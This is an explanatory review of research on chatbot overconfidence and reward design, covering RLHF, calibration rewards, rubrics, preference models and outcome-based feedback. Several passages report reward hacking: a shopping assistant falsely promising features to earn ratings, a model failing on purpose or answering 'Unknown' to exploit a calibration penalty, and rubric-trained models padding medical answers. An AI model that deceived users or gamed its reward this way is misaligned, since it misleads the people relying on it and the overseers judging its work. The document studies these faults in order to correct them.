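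Naboulsi predicted that, if reward hacking was responsible, invented sources would increase most for obscure works. They did not, even after the study added three more models to improve its chance of detecting the effect. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since a model that has learned to follow instructions might invent sources simply because someone asked for them. The fabrication rates are also uncertain because a language model classified most of the citations. In a sample that Naboulsi checked by hand, about a fifth of the citations it had called fabricated were real.

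### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. This finding concerned the probabilities inside the model, not the wording of its answers, though people often cite it as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident. Post-training can worsen calibration even when raters are unbiased. If a model is 70% sure the answer is B, always choosing B earns the most reward for correctness. Its probability for B then approaches 100%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

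In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to harm a model's calibration. The training rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, penalised it for contradicting them, and gave a bonus for confident language. Sahoo then tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions without planted answers.

Despite the paper's title, calibration hardly changed. Calibration error rose from 9.7 to 10.3 percentage points, a difference Sahoo acknowledges is not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and accuracy fell from 55.6% to 54.9%. Training was brief, and in an informal check beforehand the model had corrected the planted mistake in two of three prompts, so a longer run might have had more effect. The test also measured only option probabilities, so the model could have learned to sound more confident without the test detecting it.

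Leng and colleagues' mixed results for ordinary RLHF point the same way. Post-training can damage calibration, but it doesn't do so reliably.

### What caused the changes?

Post-training often combines imitation, preference training and training with verifiable rewards, so comparing a base model with the finished chatbot can't show which of these methods changed its behaviour. For citations, a stage-by-stage comparison showed that most of the change came before preference training.

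Experiments that change the reward or the feedback behind it provide better evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of imitations of human approval, the model's mistakes became less persuasive. When the shopping assistant received feedback after the simulated outcome instead of immediately, it became more truthful. When Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model, the chatbot's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. All three results show that the choice of what to reward matters. But the experiments used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two of the experiments covered narrow tasks.

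These results and the corrected run on the stories suggest that RLHF makes mistakes more persuasive mainly when the reward can't distinguish them from correct answers. The theorem about amplification in training predicts the same. But neither the story nor the shopping experiment shows that raters' taste for confident wording was the cause. An assistant that falsely promises 8K resolution would please a shopper who wants it, even one with no preference about tone.

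Training can make a model's mistakes more convincing and still reduce the number people accept, if it also raises accuracy enough. Suppose raters accept 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as they did with the Chatbot Arena reward. If accuracy stays at 50%, they accept 35 mistakes per 100 answers after training, up from 23. If accuracy instead rises from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run, they accept 20, down from 24.

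### How current models state their confidence

Older chatbots could be very overconfident. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini predicted it would recognise about 10 of 20 drawings but recognised fewer than one on average. When asked afterwards, it estimated that it had recognised more than 14.

In August 2026, Şenol, Bernard and Liu tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that the models should not have been able to answer reliably (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*). The questions were about invented people, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, or values deleted from a document. The models could not search the web or reason at length before answering. The table shows the results for five of them. The last column covers only unqualified answers. After each of these, the researchers asked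 the model how confident it was.

| Model | Declined or hedged | Gave a false answer without qualification | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 55 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 74 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 49% | 39 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 37 points |

These rates would be much lower for everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions to expose gaps in the models' knowledge. The large differences between models show that a chatbot can still admit ignorance after post-training.

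Newer models stated their confidence more accurately than older ones from the same families, but they didn't decline or hedge more often. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 70 points for GPT-4o mini and 37 for GPT-5.4-mini, yet both declined or hedged about 28% of the time. Between Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 5 Sonnet, the gap fell from 40 points to 14, and the share of questions on which the model declined or hedged fell from 82% to 74%.

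Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested some larger models in July 2026. Each model had to match three short handwritten answers about happiness to their writers' ages and genders, and report its confidence.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
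| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, while Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 were confident on a task where they did no better than guessing. Lee repeated the task many times but always with the same three texts, so the results are weak evidence of how well calibrated these models are on other questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence closely matched its accuracy only on average. For five of the six models in the study, including an older GPT-4o, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right.

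## Is the single number to blame for overconfidence?

If chatbots are overconfident because their reward is a single number, then changing what that number measures shouldn't help, and replacing it with several numbers should. Researchers can test the first prediction with verifiable rewards, which come from checking answers and so can't be affected by raters' dislike of hedging.

### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

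In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare chatbots to students taking an exam that gives one mark for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing the year a bridge opened. Guessing earns 0.3 marks on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. They prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this grading, however unsure the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

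If a wrong answer instead loses 3 marks, the same guess earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−3) = −1.8 on average, so the model does better to decline. With this penalty, a guess is worth making only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. In general, a penalty of L sets the threshold at L / (1 + L). The score is still one number per answer, but it now distinguishes admitting ignorance from answering wrongly, which right-or-wrong grading scores the same.

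Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Their revised paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how much scoring matters for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

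| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Average score if errors cost 1 mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models were given a prompt that set no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and overtook o4-mini, answering 21.8% correctly against 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower because it declined more often, not because it could answer fewer correctly.

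In February 2026, the researchers tested a simple precaution on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 percentage points, but raised their scores when each error lost them a mark. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who chose between methods by accuracy would have rejected the precaution.

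Telling the models about the penalty wasn't enough to make them cautious. When the prompt stated a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 marks, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

These results show that common benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much those benchmarks contribute to any chatbot's overconfidence. A benchmark score affects a model indirectly, when developers use it to decide which training methods to keep. Some false answers also arise earlier, when the model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on that task will invent some facts even if every document it learns from is accurate. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could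 learn instead.

### A single number that rewards honesty

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. They can do this with a proper scoring rule, which grades stated probabilities so that reporting one's true belief gives the best score on average. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

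Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine this charge with a payment for being right. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

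The term (q − p)² is zero only when the model states its true probability, so an honest confidence gives the highest average reward, p². A model that is 70% sure receives 0.49 on average if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. Accuracy is rewarded too, because p² grows with p. If another answer is 80% likely to be right, giving it with honest confidence raises the average reward to 0.64.

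Under this reward, the 30% guess about the bridge earns an average of 0.09 if the model labels it 30% likely, and −0.40 if the model labels it certain. Declining with zero confidence counts as a wrong answer and earns 0. The model therefore scores best by offering the guess and labeling it 30% likely.

For users, an answer labelled with its probability can be better than a fixed penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing what an acronym stands for is less harmful than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Even the same question can have different stakes. One person may ask about a drug for a pub quiz and another because she is about to take it. If neither mentions the reason, no single penalty suits both. The first objection to reward models does bear on overconfidence here, because the score can't reflect context missing from the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose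 stating the penalty in the prompt, but acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. If an answer is labelled "30% likely", each person can apply her own threshold without having to state it.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that error penalties and scoring rules are closely related. If the same question appears in many exams, each with a different confidence threshold t and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer, the model attempts only the exams whose threshold is below its stated confidence q. When each exam is weighted by 2(1 − t), the marks add up to 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which are exactly the rewards in RLCR.

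### Training on the reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They compared RLCR with an ordinary verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives calibration error in percentage points. In the fourth column, 50% is no better than chance.

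| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct answer more confident than wrong one | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 54% | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 50% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 69% | 21 |

With the correctness reward, the model was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, the same error it would have if it always reported 100% confidence. No rater had encouraged this. The reward was the same whether the model reported 40% or 100% confidence, so it did nothing to reduce the overconfidence the model started with. On the other datasets, calibration error was higher after training than before, although accuracy hardly changed. The untrained model answered a different prompt, so that comparison is less exact than the one between the two rewards. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise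 predicts that a model trained on a reward of 1 or 0 will be overconfident, because such a reward is not a proper scoring rule.

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also made the model's confidence more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which PPO-C had not done when it lowered confidence on all answers. In a separate run on maths problems, the calibration error was 10 points with RLCR and 26 with the correctness reward, at almost identical accuracy.

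The change in reward mattered more than the extra reasoning in RLCR, which trains models to analyze their own uncertainty before giving a confidence figure. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model for the same analysis, its calibration error fell only from 37 points to 34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose only from 3 points to 9.

This is strong evidence that a single-number reward doesn't have to cause overconfidence, because both rewards are scalar and the training was otherwise similar. But the RLCR model's error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. On some of those questions, it also gave incompatible answers in separate attempts, with confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

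A correct incentive doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to train a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Its calibration error fell, but the model got no better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a difficult set of maths problems than on an easier set, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

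The researchers trace this to how the model behaved before reinforcement learning, when it stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces, so if the model almost never says "40%", it is rarely rewarded for saying so, even when "40%" would get a higher reward. They prove that the push towards any confidence level shrinks in proportion as the model uses that level less often.

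To fix this, they train the model to express a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning, by having it imitate examples. For each question, they sample 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are correct, the correct ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, which average to the model's 40% success rate. Starting from this training improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, with the reward still a single number. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward but also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

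### When calibration pays too much

A scalar reward for honesty can still go wrong if the developer chooses the wrong formula. Suppose the reward is only a squared-error penalty on the model's stated confidence, with no added reward for a correct answer. A model that has a 70% chance of being right and honestly reports 70% confidence loses 0.21 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence, it loses nothing. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

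Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer removes the model's incentive to fail on purpose, provided that the penalty isn't too large. Suppose the penalty is k times the squared error, and the model accurately reports its probability p of being correct. Its average reward is then p × [1 − k(1 − p)]. When k is 1, this is p², which is never negative. When k is 2, it is negative for any p below 50%, so the model would score higher by failing on purpose. A logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, has the same effect below about 65%.

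Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with several such rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a modified set of HotpotQA questions, similar to the one Damani and colleagues used.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
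| Minus squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the charge cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. In some of these cases, the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The effect varied greatly between datasets, with accuracy falling to almost nothing on one set of maths problems and by less than half a point on another. The theory describes what reward the model could gain, but training may or may not find the behaviour that earns it. Training with one reward that the researchers had proved safe also lowered accuracy on the first set of maths problems, from 53% to 33% on the easy ones.

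Whether "Unknown" is a hack depends on what the developer wanted. A penalty of 1 for errors also makes declining the best choice when the chance of being correct is below 50%, and Kalai and colleagues would count that as good behaviour. The doubled calibration penalty sets the same threshold, but the developer didn't choose it. It also gives a deliberately false answer the same reward as an honest "Unknown", as long as the stated confidence is zero.

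### Several numbers from misled raters

RLCR works because a program determines which answers are correct. Suppose instead that human raters accept every correct answer but also 40% of wrong ones. An answer in which the model has 50% confidence then has a 70% chance of being accepted (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches the chance of acceptance, so the model learns to report 70% confidence. The formula is unchanged, and the overconfidence comes entirely from the raters' mistakes.

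Splitting the reward into several numbers doesn't correct those mistakes. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive texts, although the researchers found the most errors there. A separate factuality score trained on those reports would tend to favour assertive wording. A developer who noticed too many false answers and gave factuality more weight could make the problem worse, as this invented example shows.

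| Answer | Factuality according to raters | Helpfulness | Equal weights | Factuality counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| Hedged and correct | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 2.35 |

The correct answer wins when the scores have equal weights, but the wrong answer wins when factuality counts double, because the "factuality" score partly measures how sure the answer sounds. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, warns that a reward favouring confidence over accuracy will push a model towards detailed fabrications. This applies whether the reward contains one number or several.

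A reward can also have the wrong form without causing overconfidence. No single score can reproduce Ana, Ben and Cai's majority choices between answers about bread, but all three answers could be accurate and well calibrated. A reward of any form can measure the wrong thing, so the two faults need separate fixes.

### What one overall verdict hides

A single number can still make overconfidence harder to notice. In ordinary RLHF, a rater gives one verdict on the whole answer, so developers can't tell how much factuality counted. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged correct one. They may have noticed the mistake but disliked the hedge more, missed the mistake, or liked the wrong answer's layout. All three explanations produce a score gap of about 0.2, and the reward model passes on only the gap.

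If raters marked factuality separately, developers could check those marks on questions with known answers. They could then tell whether raters had missed errors or had noticed them but cared more about something else. Missed errors call for better checking, while errors that raters noticed but discounted call for different instructions or weights. Some developers also use separate marks to train multi-attribute reward models, which replace the single score.

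A single verdict can also hide mistakes that only specialists notice, because the other raters can outvote them when specialists are few. Separate scores for specialists and non-specialists would keep the specialists' objections visible.

This is the best argument for blaming the single number, but it applies more to how developers collect and record judgements than to the reward itself. Developers could ask for separate marks, check them, give specialists more say on matters of fact, and then combine everything into one number for training. Şenol and colleagues do something similar when they measure honesty. The 14 models they tested scored from 0.31 to 0.81 on a single composite, although nearly all did very well at finding facts in a supplied document. The researchers also report the composite's three parts, so readers can see whether a model lost marks for making false claims or for misjudging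 its own confidence.

Separate marks may not be independent either, because a rater's overall impression of a text can influence each of them. To measure how much a single verdict contributes to overconfidence, researchers could collect overall verdicts and separate marks from the same raters, and train one chatbot on each. They could train a third chatbot on the separate marks after experts had corrected the factuality marks. If the first two were equally overconfident and the third less so, the fault would lie in the raters' judgements of fact. If the second was much less overconfident than the first, asking for a single verdict would be part of the cause.

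### Questions without a known answer

Scoring rules need an outcome to compare with the stated confidence, and many requests, such as the one for a poem about a goldfish, have none. A forecast does have an outcome, but it may not be known until long after training has finished.

Other questions have answers that are hard to grade as simply right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues mention biographies, which may contain several errors of differing importance, and a question about "phones" from a user who meant landlines. Tan and colleagues list partial credit as a problem for future work, and warn that noise in the grading can affect a model's confidence. They cite one attempt to handle longer answers, in which the model attaches a confidence level to each sentence and a grader judges each sentence separately. This requires a reliable grader, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models used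 as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

RLCR also trains a confidence number that the model writes after its answer, and a user may pay more attention to the wording of the answer. A model could write "The bridge definitely opened in 1932" and then give its confidence as 60%. Numbers can sound odd in conversation too, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a chatbot that says it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

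After training on checkable questions, the RLCR model also became better calibrated on six datasets it had not trained on. But all six consisted of questions with known answers, since researchers could not otherwise have measured its calibration. The results therefore don't show whether the improvement extends to questions that can't be checked.

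## What do the alternatives to one learned score fix, and what do they cost?

When no program can check an answer, developers depend on somebody's judgement of it. Most alternatives to a single learned score are meant to preserve more of the information in that judgement, by recording several qualities separately, predicting directly which of two answers a rater would prefer, or keeping different raters' judgements separate. Two others are meant to improve the judgement, by showing raters what an answer led to or by having a second model point out the answer's mistakes.

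### Separate scores with adjustable weights

A multi-attribute reward model returns a score for each quality, and a developer or user decides how much each one counts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained one to score answers from 0 to 100 on ten attributes, using marks from people and from GPT-4. They averaged four of the attributes into a helpfulness score and used another for verbosity. A user who wants shorter answers might choose these weights:

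reward = 0.8 × helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity

Suppose a long answer scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 70 and 40. Someone who cares only about helpfulness should get the long answer. With the weights above, the long answer gets a combined score of 22 and the short one gets 32.

For each training prompt, the researchers sampled five pairs of weights and had the chatbot write 16 answers for each pair. They kept the answer with the highest reward and fine-tuned the chatbot on it, with the weights written into the system prompt. A single chatbot can then serve users with different tastes, whereas an earlier method called reward soups needs a separate model for each quality. In another method, SteerLM, users ask for particular scores, which may be impossible to meet. For example, a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in a few words is unlikely to be very helpful.

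Wang and colleagues' chatbot offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than SteerLM or a chatbot trained conventionally on preference pairs, when scored by their own reward model. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it still beat SteerLM but was only about as good as the conventional chatbot. They suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo favor different kinds of responses. They also warn that fine-tuning could make any bias in the reward model worse. Because the method uses a weighted sum, it can miss good compromises between helpfulness and brevity whatever weights are chosen.

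Asking raters to mark every quality separately is expensive, so it would be convenient to work out the separate scores from overall comparisons. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study how far this is possible. Their raters can call either answer better, call the two equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. The chance of each response is proportional to e raised to the power of its score:

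| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| First answer is better | S/2 |
| Second answer is better | −S/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ√d × SD + β |

S is the sum of the differences between the answers on d qualities, SD is the standard deviation of those differences, and α, β and γ describe the rater's habits. For example, suppose a rater compares two drafts of a letter on honesty and kindness, with α and γ set to 1 and β to 0. If the first draft is 3 points better on both, she prefers it 84% of the time. If it is 3 points more honest but 3 points less kind, she calls the drafts incomparable 94% of the time. A developer can therefore record that she has conflicting preferences, which a forced choice would hide.

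However, Drago and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind would reveal only the total across qualities, not the score for each. With two qualities, developers can't tell which is which or how large the conflicts between them are. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the data equally well. The proof assumes this model of raters and scores that are linear in known features. Under those assumptions, a developer who wants a separate factuality score has to ask raters about factuality.

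### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the ones the answer meets. Developers can read a rubric and see which criteria an answer failed, but training still uses one number.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what can go wrong with the sum. The researchers used rubrics to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. They then measured coverage, the score on the kind of criteria used in training, and appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training. A language model graded both.

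| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained with summed criteria answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. The researchers found the cause by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

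The repair puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has two criteria, and the model meets the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 50%. If the two are independent, the model earns the credit 45% of the time. Improving the hard criterion by ten percentage points raises this to 54%, while the same improvement on the easy one raises it only to 50%. Under a sum of equally weighted criteria, both improvements would raise the average score equally. Each group also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit.

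Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the formula for combining them was part of the problem. The grouped reward is still a single number, so this improvement did not require a vector reward. But even the full method left the model's appropriateness well below where it started. The damage was concentrated in medicine. In writing and dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the model trained on summed criteria, and its average over seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.6.

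Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that adding up scores on separate criteria can give the same reward to answers that meet different criteria. They borrow a method from exam marking that estimates an answer's overall quality from which criteria it passes and fails, giving more weight to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. Across four sets of prompts, their method scored 1.7 points higher than the standard training method.

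How well a rubric works also depends on the checker that applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and had three stronger models review its verdicts. Early in training on medical questions, all three reviewers rejected 39% of the criteria that the checker had newly credited. By the end, they rejected 65%. The most common mistake was to credit a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. With a stronger checker, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

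The stronger checker solved only part of the problem. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that most criteria reward an answer for including something, which encourages long answers with many claims. Adding claims can satisfy more criteria, but it also makes errors more likely.

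### Predicting each comparison directly

A general preference model reads a prompt and two answers, and predicts how likely a randomly chosen rater is to prefer the first. It doesn't have to give either answer a score of its own, so it can predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rémi Munos and co-authors proposed a way to train chatbots with such a model in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Since an answer's chance of winning depends on what it is up against, they look for a policy π that does as well as possible against its most difficult opponent π′:

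maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its policy. In the bread example, where the three raters' majorities form a cycle, a policy that always gives the brief answer loses two thirds of its comparisons with the friendly answer. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that adding a KL penalty guarantees a single equilibrium.

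The method also corrects the case where 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, but A wins 55% of its comparisons with either alternative, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy always gives A. This follows the majority but gives 45% of users the answer they like least. Although the method handles cycles, it still doesn't measure how much an answer matters to each person, so it would also leave out the college grant information that 80% of users find a slight nuisance and 20% badly need.

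Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that if preferences hardly form cycles, the game's equilibrium is close to the policy ordinary RLHF would produce if the reward were an answer's average advantage over the base model's answers. They also call the game method more pessimistic than RLHF because it optimizes against the worst opponent, and they question whether that is the right aim for a chatbot.

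A model that reads answers in pairs also takes more computing time. It needs 4,950 readings to compare 100 answers, while a reward model needs 100. A newer kind of general preference model avoids this by giving each answer a position in space and predicting the winner from the two positions. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle and beats the answers that lie less than half a turn ahead of it, so three evenly spaced answers form a cycle.

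Huang and colleagues point out a weakness in this design. Suppose a fourth answer about bread is better than the other three. To beat them all, it would need all three to lie within half a turn ahead of it, which is impossible if they are evenly spaced. Using more dimensions helps, but they prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats every member of it. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score r to the circular part:

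gap between A and B = r(A) − r(B) + c × sin(angle from A to B)

If c is 0.8 and the three answers are a third of a turn apart, each gap in the cycle is 0.69, which matches the two-to-one majorities. The fourth answer can beat all three if its r is higher. Huang and colleagues compared the hybrid with the two simpler models on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers. The table gives each model's average accuracy and, for the general preference model, shows the better of two sizes.

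| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One score (Bradley–Terry) | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The gains are small, and on the larger model the general preference model did no better than a single score. The benchmark mostly tests whether models can separate good answers from bad ones, so it can't show whether people's preferences are circular. Huang and colleagues found that the circular part of their model had probably learned some of the consistent ranking too, so the hybrid's advantage may come from extra flexibility.

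That flexibility requires more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a single score could reproduce everyone's preferences. A reward model learns about an answer from every comparison that includes it, whereas an unrestricted preference model has to learn each pair separately. The guaranteed limit on the preference model's largest error is therefore higher than the reward model's, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. With 100 answers, at 95% confidence, the limit is about six times as high, and lowering it to the reward model's level would take about 37 times as many annotations. Larger errors give a policy more to exploit during training.

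The example compares worst-case guarantees, not measured errors, and a real preference model also learns from similar answers. The example also assumes that preferences contain no cycles. If they do contain cycles, as in the bread example, a single score has an error that no amount of data can remove. General preference models therefore make the most sense when developers have many comparisons and good evidence of cycles.

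### Keeping groups and uncertainty apart

Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that hidden context affects how people judge the answer. Suppose raters who look for helpfulness give a dangerous answer 6 points and raters who look for harmlessness give it −4, while both give a refusal 0. If the two kinds of rater are equally common, the dangerous answer averages 1 and ranks above the refusal. A cautious developer can instead rank answers by a score near the bottom of each answer's range, which puts the refusal first. In the researchers' test on jailbreaks, ranking this way put harmful answers above safe ones less often.

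Mixture methods, such as the algorithm from Chidambaram and colleagues, alternate between estimating which group each rater belongs to and refitting each group's model to its likely members. This works much better when each rater makes several choices. Suppose half the raters pick formal answers 80% of the time, and the other half pick casual ones 80% of the time. If a rater makes one choice and it is formal, the probability that she belongs to the first group is 80%, but if she makes five choices and four are formal, it is over 98%. Choosing which group's model a chatbot should follow for a new user also requires some information about that user.

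The MaxMin method from Chakraborty and colleagues trains one policy for whichever group is worst off. It repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the policy to do better for that group. But comparing these averages requires a common scale, which people's choices between answers don't provide. Adding 100 to every score from one group's reward model would change none of its predictions, yet the method would then ignore that group because its average was so high. Developers have to set the scales themselves, for example by making each group's average score for the base model's answers zero. The method also gives a group with 1% of users as much weight as a group with 99%, so a small group with extreme tastes can control the result.

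Uncertainty about the reward model itself is easier to measure. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and measured how much their predictions varied. The models' average prediction matched the correct label 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where predictions varied least, and 59.4% of the time on the tenth where they varied most. Developers could ask people to review this last group.

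The researchers also trained two chatbots against each other, one to write answers that would keep the five models in agreement and the other to write alternatives that would make them disagree. The share of answer pairs that the models judged wrongly, with disagreement above a set threshold, rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. However, a language model supplied all the labels, and the researchers have not yet tested whether correcting these mistakes makes the preference models more reliable. Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all five models share, such as a bias against hedged answers learned from similar raters.

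### Helping raters judge better

Someone still has to set the weights, group the criteria, or choose between following the majority and protecting the worst-off group, because the user gets one answer. Richer scores make these decisions easier to see and sometimes let users make them. But they don't help raters who can't tell which answer is correct. If 55% of raters choose an unhedged wrong answer over a hedged correct one, an accurate general preference model predicts 55%, and without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy gives the wrong answer every time. Splitting raters into groups doesn't help if every group makes the same mistake.

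Raters may judge better once they know what an answer led to. In *RLHS*, evaluators rate a shopping assistant after a language model has simulated how the purchase turned out. The assistant can no longer earn a good rating by falsely promising an 8K screen, because the simulated outcome depends on the actual product. In a test with 200 people, half talked to an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome.

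| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision is −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that has the feature. People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned what they had bought, so immediate ratings could not have shown which assistant was better.

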